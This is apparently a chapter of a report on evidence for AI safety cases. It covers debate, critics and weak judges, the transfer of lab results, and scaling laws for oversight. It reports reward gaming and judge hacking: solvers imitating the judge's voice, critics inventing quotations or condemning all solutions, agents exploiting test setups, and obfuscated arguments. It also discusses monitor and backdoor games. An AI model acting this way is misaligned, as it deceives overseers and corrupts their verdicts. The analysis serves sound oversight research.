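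On less familiar topics, Carro and colleagues found that people who began with a false general belief improved most, from 20 to 44 per cent, though they were still wrong more often than right. When models were instructed to hold the false belief, Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 13 to 8 per cent after debates, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's rose from 4 to 20. The instructions also told the models to change their minds if the arguments were good enough, so the results may partly reflect how each model interprets instructions. A safety case should report results for such groups separately. The company's reviewers will often start by believing that a program is fine because it runs and its plots look sensible, and the company needs to know how often a debate changes their minds when they are wrong.

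For a developer who plans to use model judges, the human result is a reason to try debate, but little more. The results in the table range from a gain of 6 points to a loss of 25 on the same kind of question, so the developer has to test the particular model, with its final instructions and with the arguments in both orders. Such a test is cheap, as Elasky and colleagues estimate that each of their full debates on code cost about six cents or less.

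Results from model judges are no easier to apply to people. The successful judges in the code experiments traced programs step by step on hundreds of problems without getting tired or bored. The reviewer might skip that work when he is tired, but he can also run the code, which those judges did not do. We can't tell from these differences whether a critic would help him more or less than it helped them.

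Some developers would need both kinds of evidence. The sketch by Buhl, Pfau and colleagues relies on a model that imitates human judges, so experiments with people help show whether human judgement is good enough to imitate. Given how differently people and ready-made models responded to the same debates, a developer can't assume that the model imitates people accurately.

### A ranking without an error rate

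A well-run comparison can show that one protocol gave more accurate verdicts than another under the stated conditions. For example, Opus 4.5 judged Opus 4.6's solutions to ARC-AGI-2 puzzles more accurately with a critic than when the proposer only defended its own answer. A developer can use this result in a safety case to justify choosing debate over open consultancy for similar work.

An accuracy gain from debate doesn't show that the judge is seldom wrong. The Opus pair had the largest gain of the five pairs, but its judge still approved almost half of the wrong solutions after debates. The published percentages correspond to 47 wrong solutions among 119 puzzles, of which the judge approved 33 under consultancy and 22 after debates. The gpt-oss pair gained nothing but ended with a lower overall error rate than the Opus pair, 16.9 per cent compared with 19.3, although the tasks were different.

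## From small models and checkable tasks to deployment

In the debate experiments, existing models judged contest programs and grid puzzles. The reviewer's agent writes research code and may be more capable than any model in those experiments. A different judge will also assess its work. A developer who cites the experiments in a safety case assumes the gain would be about the same despite these differences.

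### When a small experiment can stand in for a large one

König, Pawelczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research*, write this assumption as an equation. They start from a training recipe, ψ, which is everything a developer controls when training a model, such as its architecture, data and settings. A treatment, a, is a change to the recipe, and y is the outcome of interest. The effect of the treatment is the average outcome with the change minus the average outcome without it:

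τ(a, y; ψ) = E[y(a) | ψ] − E[y(∅) | ψ]

Measuring this directly would mean training the large model several times, which almost nobody can afford. Researchers therefore run the experiment with a cheaper recipe, ψ′, usually a smaller version of the same model. The cheaper recipe is externally valid for that treatment, outcome and target if

τ(a, y; ψ) = τ(a, y; ψ′).

In the DeepMind experiment on debate training, adding a critic raised a model's accuracy on mathematics problems by 2.1 points. That model is a valid proxy for a company's larger model if a critic would raise the larger model's accuracy by the same amount.

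Even if assistance had the same effect in deployment as in the lab, the developer could not work out an error rate from that effect alone, because the error rate also depends on how well reviewers perform without assistance in deployment. The equation is also stricter than necessary, since a larger benefit in deployment would violate it but do no harm.

König and colleagues keep the treatment and the outcome fixed in this definition. If researchers replace either with something that takes fewer resources, they may no longer measure what they set out to measure. The paper treats this as a problem of construct validity and gives privacy research as one example. Studies that fine-tune a model on private data tend to overestimate how much the model would leak after ordinary pretraining, because fine-tuning repeats each example many times. A safety case needs both kinds of validity, though König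 and colleagues concede that the boundary between them can be blurry.

A safety case built on laboratory results usually needs the effect to persist through four changes. The overseen system will be larger or more capable than the models in the experiment. It will do different tasks, such as writing research code instead of solving contest problems. Its judge will also be different, and may be an employee instead of a paid participant, or a newer model. Finally, much of its work will have no answer key, which the experimenters needed for scoring. An effect can persist through one of these changes and disappear under another, so the developer has to give evidence for each.

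### From 0.97 to no measurable gain

Anthropic's April 2026 study of automated research tested whether a result would transfer across tasks and model scales. The weak teacher had half a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and the student had 4 billion. Wen and colleagues chose this pair because the gap between them was substantial, the teacher did better than guessing, and a training run took less than two hours. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods on a dataset where the task is to pick the better of two chat responses. They recovered 0.23 of the performance gap. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five days, 800 hours in total, and recovered 0.97. The researchers disqualified some of the agents' entries because their scores came from exploiting the test setup.

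The researchers then applied two of the agents' methods to the new tasks of judging whether solutions to maths and programming problems were correct. They could adjust settings but not change the methods. According to Anthropic, the best method recovered 0.94 of the gap on maths and 0.47 on code. The other recovered 0.75 on maths but worsened results on code. It relied heavily on the strong model's own predictions before training, which were much worse for code than for maths.

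In a harder test, the researchers applied one method to Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training infrastructure and a dataset of preferences about helpfulness. The best configuration gained 0.5 points, which was within the noise. Anthropic calls this the agents' most effective method in its summary, but Wen and colleagues say it was one that had recovered 0.78 of the gap on the small models. Nobody has reported a production-model test of the method that recovered 0.97.

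The transferred method first prompts the untrained strong model to choose the better of two responses, using several wordings, and measures how strongly it favors one. It combines these preferences with the teacher's labels to estimate which labels are probably wrong, then trains the model on the corrected labels. On the production data, the preferences were too weak to correct much. Wen and colleagues suspect that they failed to elicit the model's knowledge because they asked only for a one-letter answer, without reasoning first.

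This explanation is plausible, and it fits the failure on code, since both methods depended on the strong model's existing judgments. Even if it is right, a developer relying on the method would have to draw out the same knowledge and, without true labels, might not notice having failed. The attempt is also weak evidence against transfer, because it involved one method on one dataset and a result within the noise is compatible with a small real gain. Wen and colleagues give no ceiling for it either, so we cannot tell what share of the gap half a point would be.

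Testing a method on harder questions, or on questions from a different source, may not show whether it transfers. Each dataset in the study had a second test set of such questions, and on maths and code, methods that exploited patterns in the data still did well on them. Wen and colleagues therefore recommend testing every method on datasets that were not used to develop it.

### Withheld benchmarks and larger models

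In August 2026 Anthropic reported more success with transfer, although for a different kind of result. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents search for training methods that reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour, including deception and giving in to a user's mistaken beliefs. The agents worked on open models of 2 to 7 billion parameters and tried to improve scores on three to five benchmarks for each kind of misbehaviour.

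The researchers tested the methods in three further ways. On a benchmark that the agents had never seen, the top method beat the untrained model for all ten failures. The gains persisted when the researchers applied selected methods to models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. The methods also reduced misbehaviour in almost all the audits with Petri, a tool in which one model invents scenarios to provoke another into behaving badly. (Agents reduced the same failures on models of 32 and 72 billion parameters too, but they developed those methods on the large models themselves, so this was no test of transfer.)

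When the agents had only one benchmark to improve, their methods did not generalise. That may partly explain the difference from April, when the agents developed their methods on a single dataset. The August methods also had to transfer across a smaller increase in model size, since a model 4.7 times larger than a small one is still fairly small.

Another experiment was closer to production. Claude Sonnet 5 designed training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its alignment training. The best of more than fifty attempts scored 65 per cent on a Petri audit, compared with 72 per cent for the released Opus 4.8. But Sonnet 5 was trying to raise that same audit score. The two models were also nearly equal in capability, with Sonnet 5 at 156 and Opus 4.8 at 158 on a common index, so the experiment provides little evidence about cases where the student is much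 more capable than its supervisor.

For a safety case, the August results support the claim that a training fix found on a small model can also work on a somewhat larger one. They are not evidence that a judge's accuracy carries over, because benchmarks were used to determine which methods worked. Chen and colleagues chose these failures because benchmarks can score them, and contrast them with scalable oversight, which they class as hard to supervise. Anthropic adds that audits like Petri are only proxies for real-world misbehaviour, and that nobody tested whether the gains would last through extensive further training on other tasks. A production model would normally go through such training.

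### What a trend adds to a single result

A test on one larger model shows whether an effect survived one step. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, instead measured how oversight changes across many models of different strength. In each of four games, one model acts as the overseer and another tries to defeat it. The researchers played the models against each other and rated them in both roles with the Elo system used in chess. With ratings E_G for the overseer and E_H for its opponent, the overseer's chance of winning is

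p = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400)).

The overseer has a 50 per cent chance of winning if the two ratings are equal, and one chance in eleven if its own is 400 points lower. The researchers measured general capability by each model's rating on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two models' answers. They then fitted lines to show how skill in each game rises with general capability, and calculated how well oversight would work if the overseen system were 400 points above the first overseer.

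| Game | The overseer's task | What changes as models get more capable | Estimated success at a gap of 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five villagers must find the killer among them | Both sides improve, the villagers faster | 13.5% |
| Debate | A judge must pick the correct side | Judges improve, debaters hardly do | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | An auditor must spot a hidden flaw in a program | Both sides improve, the attackers faster | 10.0% |
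| Wargames | A monitor must stop a simulated AI from escaping | Monitors improve, escaping AIs hardly do | 9.4% |

Success generally falls as the gap widens. At this gap, Debate has a much higher success rate than the other games, but it is less than two percentage points above the 50% that a judge would achieve by guessing. Random players almost never win the other games. In Wargames, opponents hardly improved with capability, so the low estimate is probably due more to the game favouring them at every capability level than to the gap.

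Engels and colleagues calculated the percentages in the last column rather than observing them. The percentages are for nested oversight, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks the next. Every check has to succeed, so three checks that each have an 80 per cent chance of success would all succeed only 51 per cent of the time. For each game, the researchers chose the number of steps that gave the best result. They assumed that every model lies on the fitted lines, that the lines never level off, and that a mistake at one step does not affect the next.

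A trend is still better evidence than a single point. Suppose a company tests its reviewers on four successive versions of its agent, and they approve 4, 6, 8 and then 10 per cent of the flawed programs. Extending the trend gives a forecast of 12 per cent for the fifth version, whereas the company might expect about 10 from the last figure alone. The company can also test its forecasting by fitting a line to the first three results and checking whether it predicts the fourth. Because that test could have failed, passing it is a reason to take the forecast for the fifth version more seriously.

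Extrapolation goes wrong when the cause of a trend stops or changes. In Backdoor Code, more capable attackers won more often because more of their backdoors worked as programs. Once a backdoor worked, a stronger attacker was no more likely to get it past the auditor. This improvement has to stop when nearly every backdoor works, and the attackers' line would then flatten. The line would get steeper if attackers also began to hide their backdoors better. Nobody could tell from the fitted line which would happen.

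Scaling laws for ordinary training have also had mixed success. König and colleagues cite a case in which developers accurately predicted the performance of a 67-billion-parameter model from models trained with a thousandth of the computing power. They also cite several studies in which such laws held only while the mix of training data stayed the same. Researchers also cannot use smaller models to study an ability that appears only above a certain size. König and colleagues conclude that experiments with small models alone cannot establish that a trend continues, so someone has to check it at the larger scale. A company could do this with the next version of its agent if it could still tell which programs were flawed.

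### Unfamiliar data

Weak supervision can fail on new data even when the models stay the same. In the image experiments by Jeon and colleagues, students often did worse than their teachers when teachers trained on clean photographs had to label corrupted ones. The researchers compare such a teacher to a radiologist who is used to one machine and misreads scans from another. The company's reviewers would be in a similar position if they had learned to check code written by people and then had to check an agent's code, written in an unfamiliar style.

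Jeon and colleagues also found a possible remedy. Weak models that differed only in the random starting point of their training varied much more in accuracy on unfamiliar data than on familiar data. They therefore gave the student several teachers and let it learn how much weight to give each, beginning with examples on which all the teachers agreed. In most cases the student learned to give the most accurate teacher the most weight, without being told which one that was. On unfamiliar data the method did more than 30 per cent better than the alternatives.

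A company could apply the idea by using several critics and looking more closely at programs they disagree on. This would not help with a flaw that all of them overlook, and language models used as judges often make the same mistakes. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, compared a small model's single verdict with a majority vote of five attempts by the same model. Accuracy rose only from 46.3 to 48.2 per cent, because the attempts nearly always went wrong on the same questions. Combining different models also helped less than it would have if their errors had been independent.

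### A different judge

In their main experiment, Yang and colleagues had eight models judge the same answers from four datasets, mostly by choosing the better of two chatbot responses. Replacing the smallest Qwen3 model with one nearly twenty times its size raised accuracy from 46.3 to 67.8 per cent on a dataset of deliberately misleading comparisons. But accuracy fell from 77.9 to 76.9 per cent on a broader set of comparisons, and from 59.5 to 53 per cent on technical questions. Successive releases of another company's model, MiniMax, brought no reliable improvement on any dataset. The latest MiniMax version changed 14.7 per cent of its verdicts when the researchers swapped the order of the two responses.

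These judges were rating chatbots, not overseeing stronger systems, but a company that upgrades its judge during a deployment faces the same problem. If the share of programs the judge approves then rises, the agent may have improved or the new judge may be more lenient. The company can distinguish these explanations by having both judges assess the same programs, preferably ones whose correct verdicts it already knows.

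When the judges are human, the conditions of the experiment matter as much as the choice of people. Recchia and colleagues point out that the ideal judge of a debate has no prior opinion and does not know which side the untrusted model favours, because people tend to accept evidence for what they already believe. The reviewer does know which verdict the agent favours, because the agent has handed him the work as finished. An experiment with blind judges may therefore overstate how well he will do.

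People also make mistakes when they carry out checks. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) gives mathematical guarantees for a person questioning a single model, but they depend on two rates that have to be established for each application: how often a check lets a false claim through, and how often the person performs the check incorrectly. If these rates were 4 and 5 per cent for the reviewer, a false claim would survive one round of checking at most 9 per cent of the time. The company could take the theorem from a laboratory, but it would have to measure both rates with its own staff.

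### Questions without an answer key

A company can narrow the other gaps by testing a larger model, tasks more like those in deployment, or the judge it intends to use. These tests all need an answer key, so they cannot narrow the gap between checkable and uncheckable questions. The company most needs a judge for questions that have no answer key.

There are reasons to expect judges to do worse on those questions. In a dispute about a contest program, one side can name an input on which the program fails, and the judge can trace what happens. If the agent claims that a new evaluation detects deception in AI systems, the dispute may end in a disagreement about what counts as deception, which the judge can't settle by running or looking up anything. The survey *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) describes a similar limit for methods that reward a model for each correct step of its reasoning. Most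 of the evidence for these methods comes from mathematics and code, where individual steps can be verified, but open-ended work by agents often has no verified answers for each step. The survey therefore calls it premature to rank these methods against debate for agents in production.

Much of the reviewer's work lies between these extremes. Someone could establish whether a program is sound, but it would take about two weeks, which is too long to do every time. A company can still get some of these answers, in at least four ways.

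Developers can score some of their reviewers' verdicts against answers that arrive later. Suppose the agent reports that a cheaper training method will work as well as the current one at full scale. The company will find out when it trains its next model, and can then check the verdict its reviewers gave months before. The answer cannot have leaked into anyone's training data, because it did not exist when the reviewers gave their verdict. Chen and colleagues suggest something similar for rare kinds of misbehaviour. They would train a model to forecast failures from what developers knew about one generation of systems, and score it on the failures that appeared in the next.

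By the time the company learns the answer, though, it has already acted on the result and may have replaced the agent. The sample is also biased, because a company mostly follows up work it has approved and so seldom learns which rejections were mistaken. And some flaws never have a visible effect. If an agent had made an evaluation slightly too lenient, the evaluation would keep producing reassuring results and nobody would have a reason to check it again.

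**Planted errors.** The engineers in the reviewers' trial knew that the flaw they had added to a program was wrong, so they did not need to know whether the rest of the program was sound. Planted errors can therefore be used even in research that nobody can fully check. They can also help estimate how many real errors remain. In the trial, reviewers caught 238 of 250 planted flaws (95.2 per cent). Suppose they also found 40 flaws that the agent had made itself. If these were as easy to spot as the planted ones, the agent made about 42 in total and reviewers missed about two. If reviewers caught the agent's own flaws only half as often as the planted ones, it made about 84 and they missed about 44.

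The estimate depends almost entirely on how closely the planted flaws resemble real ones. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that the backdoors in their game were often obvious to people, since they only had to pass automated tests, and that real attacks can spread across several files. A company could have a model as capable as its agent plant the flaws, which should make them harder to find, but the company would have to be sure that the model was really trying. Planted errors are also of little use for measuring false alarms. A reviewer who objects to a line that nobody tampered with may have found a real mistake, so somebody would have to investigate before counting the objection as a false alarm.

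**Experts with far more time.** Paying engineers to spend two weeks on each of fifty programs gives the most direct answer key for the agent's actual work, but the engineers may overlook the same flaws as the reviewers. Suppose 100 programs are flawed and the engineers find the flaws in 90. The reviewers approve five of those 90 and all ten that the engineers missed. The company would calculate a miss rate of 5 out of 90, or 5.6 per cent, when the true rate was 15 per cent. A second team would reveal part of the problem by checking some of the programs with a different method, such as rebuilding the experiment from its written description without reading the code.

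When no expert can settle a question, a company could use the complementary labels described in *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision*, which only rule an answer out. Suppose each question has four options, and a specialist has ruled out one of the three wrong ones, chosen at random. A wrong answer from the system then has a one-in-three chance of being the one the specialist ruled out. If the system gives the ruled-out answer on 5 per cent of the questions, it is wrong on about 15 per cent. This estimate is less precise than one based on labels that give the correct answer, so the paper also combines many complementary labels with a few of those. The method works best for questions with a fixed list of options, which tasks involving research code seldom have.

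**Tests on the deployed system.** A company that tests its own agent does not have to extrapolate from small models to large ones. It could ask the agent to redo experiments that its staff have finished but not published, and see whether the reviewers accept wrong results. This would test the actual agent and reviewers on realistic work. However, it would only cover tasks that people had managed to complete, and the agent might behave differently if it recognised them as tests. In the safety case sketch by Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, training continues throughout the deployment, so the company would also have to repeat the test as the agent changed.

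None of this gives an error rate for work that nobody can check. A company could look for a trend by grouping its test programs by how long the engineers took to reach a verdict. If reviewers approved about 5 per cent of the flawed programs whether the engineers' verdict had taken an hour, a day or two weeks, the company would have somewhat more reason to expect a similar rate just beyond that range. If the rate rose from 3 to 5 to 9 per cent, the company should expect a higher rate on harder work, and could limit the agent to jobs that its engineers can still check.

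## Whether the gains survive a system that is trying to win

Suppose the company has tested its reviewers on programs the agent wrote, checked their verdicts against correct ones from its engineers, and found that the reviewers approve 5 per cent of the flawed programs. It then trains the agent for another month, using the reviewers' verdicts as the reward. The 5 per cent was measured on programs written before that training, which may have changed the kinds of flaw the agent produces.

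### Average errors and selected errors

The 5 per cent miss rate is an average over the flawed programs that the agent happened to write. Training the agent on the reviewers' verdicts leaves mostly flaws that the reviewers miss, and this can happen quickly.

Suppose that 5 of every 100 flawed programs contain a kind of flaw that the reviewers always miss, and they always catch the other 95. Suppose also that each round of training doubles the ratio of missed programs to caught ones. After five rounds the ratio is 160 to 95, and the reviewers approve 63 per cent of the flawed programs. After ten rounds it is 5,120 to 95, and they approve 98 per cent. The reviewers' ability has not changed, and they would still miss only 5 per cent of the flawed programs in the original sample.

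Judge hacking means winning a judge's approval by exploiting its systematic errors instead of by being right. An agent can do this without intending to deceive, because training reinforces whatever the judge approved.

Random errors are less dangerous. If the reviewers miss one flaw in twenty because they are tired, the agent can't learn which flaws to produce. It could still submit many versions, though. If it submitted 20 flawed ones and the company accepted the first to win approval, a flawed version would be accepted 64 per cent of the time. One trial can't show which kind of error the reviewers make, but the company could give the same programs to a second group. If both groups approve mostly the same flawed programs, the errors are systematic and the agent could learn to exploit them in training.

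Debate experiments that don't train a model don't show whether the gains survive a system that is trying to win. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* tested whether debate gives a weaker judge better labels for rewarding a stronger model, but did not train a model on those labels. We therefore don't know how quickly training would multiply the judge's remaining mistakes.

### DeepMind's training experiment

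Early attempts to train debaters did not make judges significantly more accurate. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) reported the first gain, on reading questions where the researchers assigned each debater a side. The August 2026 study by Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind, which reported recovering 45 per cent of the performance gap, was closer to the company's problem because it tracked the accuracy of the trained model's own solutions, and of the judge's verdicts on them, during training.

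The researchers trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class. The judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a smaller model that they never updated. The problems resembled those of a well-known American mathematics competition. The researchers had the answers but used them only for measurement and for the ceiling run. At first the trained model solved slightly fewer problems than the judge, but it soon solved more.

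In the baseline, the model wrote a solution and the judge voted eight times on whether the final answer was correct. The model's reward was the share of votes in its favour. In the debate version, a critic argued against the solution before the judge voted. If six of the eight votes went to the solution, the solver received a reward of 0.75 and the critic 0.25. One model played both roles and learned from both.

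To follow the judge, Kenton and colleagues used the Matthews correlation coefficient, or MCC. With TP for correct solutions the judge accepts, TN for wrong ones it rejects, FP for wrong ones it accepts and FN for correct ones it rejects,

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)).

An MCC of 1 means that every verdict is right, and 0 means that the verdicts are unrelated to the truth. The invented examples below, each with 1,000 solutions, show why the researchers did not rely on simpler measures.

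| | Early in training | Late in training |
|---|---|---|
| Correct solutions accepted | 540 of 600 | 693 of 700 |
| Wrong solutions accepted | 80 of 400 | 270 of 300 |
| Share of all solutions accepted | 62% | 96% |
| Judge's accuracy | 86% | 72% |
| MCC | 0.71 | 0.22 |

A developer without an answer key would see only the third row, which looks like progress. In this example the solver has improved, from 60 to 70 per cent correct, but the judge now accepts nine in ten wrong solutions.

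In the baseline, the judge's MCC fell steadily. The solver's reward kept rising while its accuracy peaked and then declined. The solver learned to assert its answers with authority, skip steps and write comments as if it were the judge or the critic. By 30 per cent of the way through training, it was writing such comments about nine times in ten. The judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. With a critic, the MCC stayed stable for much longer and accuracy stayed near its peak.

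As Kenton and colleagues argue, this stability matters more than the two points gained at the peak, because a developer without an answer key can't tell when to stop training.

One of their side experiments is less reassuring. When they trained on a fifth of the problems, the baseline's skill at persuading the judge carried over to new problems better than its mathematical skill did. They suggest this is because a judge's weaknesses are much the same on every question, while mathematical skills are more specific. If so, an agent could learn a trick on the few programs where it works best and then use it everywhere.

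### A weaker judge

To test how much the result depended on the judge, the researchers turned off its hidden reasoning and limited its responses to fewer than fifty words. The weakened judge's MCC fell most without a critic, less with one, and least when the solver could also reply to the critic. With this reply, the solver became nearly as accurate as it did under the standard judge with a critique alone. In preliminary runs with the standard judge, adding the reply had made no difference.

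A critique alone was much less robust with the weakened judge than with the standard one. The critic often bluffed, for instance by inventing quotations, and the judge was easily swayed. A developer who cites the stable MCC therefore has to name the judge used and repeat the experiment for any other judge. Little can be inferred from the length of the judge's assessments, because with the weakened judge they shrank under every protocol, including the one that worked best.

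Kenton and colleagues also instructed some solvers to give wrong answers. Training overrode the instruction, and those solvers ended up about as accurate as the others, apparently because solving the problem was the easier way to win. The researchers call this a relatively mild test, since they did not try a model that had learned to misbehave. Training also overrode the usual prompt's instruction that the critic confirm correct solutions. The critic's reward depended on defeating the solver, and by late in training it rarely conceded that a solution was correct.

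### The cap on critics

The stable result came from runs that limited critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words. Without a limit, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and soon won almost every debate, because the judge favoured length. Kenton and colleagues conclude that debate training probably leads to judge hacking unless developers restrict the players. The high win rate made this failure easy to notice, but a critic that won a modest number of debates unfairly would be harder to detect without an answer key.

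The cap may force a critic to leave out what the judge needs to know. In 150 words, a critic could direct the judge to line 2,140 and say that the data split looks odd, but might not have room to explain why the split spoils the result. The judge might then dismiss a correct objection.

A similar trade-off appears when AI systems persuade people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with nearly 19,000 text conversations in total. In three of them, AI models and people argued for policy positions. The human persuaders included 56 elite competitive debaters, four of them world champions. On a 100-point scale of agreement, AI moved people 4.6 points further than the debaters did, and it still led by 4.1 points after the debaters had practised against it. The AI's messages averaged 294 words, compared with 54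 for the debaters. When the researchers made the AI write messages as short and as slowly as a debater's, it had no detectable lead (95 per cent interval −1.7 to 1.6). In the fourth experiment, AI raised more than three times as much for a children's charity as professional canvassers did.

These results do not measure judges' errors, because political positions have no answer key. Nobody argued the other side, so the set-up was closer to consultancy than to debate. But Hackenburg and colleagues attribute the AI's advantage mainly to how much information it could supply quickly. A length limit would remove that advantage equally from a system that misleads its judge and from one that explains a real mistake.

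### When the critic wins unfairly

*Research update: RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking* (Wells, Velja and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar experiment, run at about the same time with open models. A 30-billion-parameter Qwen model proposed and criticised solutions to competition mathematics problems, and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model judged them. In the longer version of the debate, the proposer answered the critique and the critic then gave a final reply.

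The proposer's accuracy rose throughout, and its final accuracy with debate was between those of the consultancy run and the run trained on true answers. Yet in the longer debates the judge got much worse after the first fifty training steps, mostly because it rejected more and more correct solutions. The critic had learned to condemn everything in harsh, emotive language. It often agreed with the solution at first and attacked it only in the final turn, when the proposer could no longer reply. The same behaviour also misled a stronger judge, but more slowly.

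Wells and colleagues blame the rules of the game, under which the critic gained only from rejections and spoke last. They could penalise baseless critiques or have both sides make their final statements at the same time, but they don't know whether these changes would produce a robust protocol or just expose another failure. Kenton and colleagues instead suspect that the results differ from their own because the Qwen model had nearly mastered its problems before training began, and so had little left to learn about mathematics.

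The proposer was able to improve under such a bad judge because a judge that rejects most solutions can still reject the good ones slightly less often, and that difference is enough to train on. A harsh critic may therefore do little harm if the company needs verdicts only as a training signal. But if its reviewers also use debate to decide which programs to accept, they will reject sound programs, and they might then start to ignore the critic even when it is right.

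Wells and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence is thin. Their published curves come from a single random seed, and they put more work into the debate prompts than the consultancy prompts. They make no claim about which method is better.

### Selection as a cheap stand-in for training

Training runs are expensive, so Gould, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Debate with self-play best-of-N optimization*, imitated their effect by selection. In best-of-N, a model produces several answers and the experimenter keeps the one the judge likes most. Given a pool of N answers, the chance that the best of n random draws is the answer ranked r-th from the bottom is

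P = (r/N)ⁿ − ((r − 1)/N)ⁿ.

With 50 answers, the one the judge rates highest comes up 2 per cent of the time in one draw and 18 per cent of the time in ten. If that answer is a flawed program that looks excellent, its weight in the results grows ninefold, although neither the model nor the judge has changed.

Arcadia Alignment, a research group, used Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 as solver and critic and a weaker open model as judge. For each of 28 questions, the team generated 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals of each critique, which cost about $500 per question. On programming problems, selecting solutions for the judge's approval without a critic made them less accurate. Adding a critic removed this effect, and adding a rebuttal raised accuracy further. But on formal mathematical proofs, the rebuttal lowered accuracy, and letting the solver think longer helped more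 than debate did. On grid puzzles, accuracy rose by about 20 points even without a critic.

| Experiment | Accuracy of the solutions | The judge's verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Kenton and colleagues, no critic | Rose, then fell | MCC fell steadily |
| Kenton and colleagues, critic with a word limit | Rose and held | MCC stable for much longer |
| Wells and colleagues, critic with the last word | Rose throughout | Rejected more and more correct solutions |
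| Gould and colleagues, programming, no critic | Fell | Approved more solutions |
| Gould and colleagues, programming, critic added | Rose | Approved fewer solutions than without a critic |

The teams disagree about whether the critic needs to be trained. Gould and colleagues found no detectable benefit from also selecting the most effective critiques, so an ordinary prompted critic did as well. Kenton and colleagues did no better than the baseline with a frozen critic in preliminary runs, and they call training the critic essential. The choice matters because a frozen critic can't learn to exploit the judge, but it also can't adapt once the solver has learned what the critic overlooks.

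The difference in method may explain the disagreement. Best-of-N works on each question separately, so it cannot reproduce a trick that a model learns on one question and reuses on the next. The Arcadia judge also gave a one-word verdict without reasoning, and the debaters had no hidden space for reasoning. Gould and colleagues treat success under best-of-N selection as necessary for a protocol but not sufficient. The method is therefore useful for rejecting protocols before a training run, but it provides little evidence for a safety case.

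### Style and human judges

Nobody has trained a model for thousands of steps against human judges, because people judge far too slowly. Researchers can instead write manipulative arguments themselves and test whether they mislead people. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) did this in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, using four detective stories whose culprits were known. In each debate, one model accused the culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. A participant who had not read the story decided who was guilty, with a small bonus for being right.

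There was one plain debate per story. In the other 64 debates, one side used a style meant to exploit a known bias in judgement: greater length, technical-sounding language, faulty reasoning or an early framing that affects how the rest is read. The correct side used the style in half of these debates, and the incorrect side used it in the other half. Across 369 participants, the styles moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards whichever side used them (95 per cent interval 2.9 to 14.2). The estimates for single styles ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, and none was statistically significant.

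People also chose correctly 63 per cent of the time when the true accuser spoke first and 41 per cent when the true accuser spoke second. This difference looks larger than the effect of style, but it may not come from speaking order. The researchers fixed the order within each story, so the comparison is between two stories and two others, and the second pair may have been harder.

The shift of 8.6 points is probably larger than first attempts at the same style of debate would produce, because Liu and colleagues kept a manipulated debate only if it moved at least one of six AI judges in the intended direction and none in the other, and they regenerated the rest. But training would also select for influence, with many more attempts and against the actual judge, so a trained system might mislead its judge more than these debates misled people.

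The study can't show whether debate makes people more or less vulnerable than other protocols, because no participants read a single accuser using the same styles without an opponent. If such an accuser would have moved verdicts by 20 points, debate more than halved the damage, but if the accuser would have moved them by only 5, debate increased it. The models were also instructed to use these styles, so the study doesn't show whether training would lead to them. It does show that giving an opponent the chance to reply did not make the judges immune to these styles.

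### Blind spots and juries

In his talk *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?*, the cognitive scientist Voudouris gives a general reason to expect such failures. When a judge makes systematic errors, debaters can steer the argument towards the questions the judge gets wrong. A judge who is right about 95 per cent of questions may then spend most debates on the other 5 per cent.

He proposes a jury as a partial remedy. If each of eleven jurors independently has a 30 per cent chance of being wrong, a majority will be wrong only 8 per cent of the time. But if debaters find a question on which a shared bias raises each juror's chance of being wrong to 60 per cent, a majority will be wrong 75 per cent of the time, and the company would do better with a single juror on that question.

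*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* includes a test of small juries. The accuracy of human juries rose from 46 to 65 per cent when they voted after a debate, with votes weighted by confidence. No AI jury's combined vote was significantly more accurate than its members' original answers, and seven jurors did no better than three. Nobody had trained the debaters to persuade these juries, so even the human result applies only to ordinary arguments. A company would need to know whether its jurors would still disagree with one another once a system had learned what persuades most of them.

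UK AISI's *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* proposes changing the debate protocol itself, which would also solve only part of the problem.

### Arguments too costly to refute

A debater can also mislead a judge who has no particular blind spot. UK AISI describes the obfuscated arguments problem, which Beth Barnes identified in 2020, as a way for a dishonest system to stop an honest one from efficiently pointing out its mistakes. For example, the agent might defend a false result with a chain of twenty steps, one of which is wrong. The critic has good reason to think the result is false, but finding the bad step would take more computing power than either side has. The reviewer sees twenty plausible steps and a critic who can't name a flaw, so he will probably side with the agent.

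In 2025, Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed prover-estimator debate to remove this advantage. The prover breaks its claim into smaller claims. The estimator says how probable each one is, but does not have to say which is false. The prover then picks an estimate and says whether it is too high or too low. The two sides repeat this process on that smaller claim until they reach something a person can judge. The prover gains if it can reliably find estimates that are wrong in a direction it can predict.

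In the example, the estimator can give each of the twenty steps a 95 per cent chance of being right. The prover does not know where the flaw is either, so it cannot gain by challenging any of these estimates. If the steps are treated as independent, the chance that all twenty hold is 0.95²⁰, or 36 per cent. That is too low for the judge to accept the result, so the critic does not need to find the mistake.

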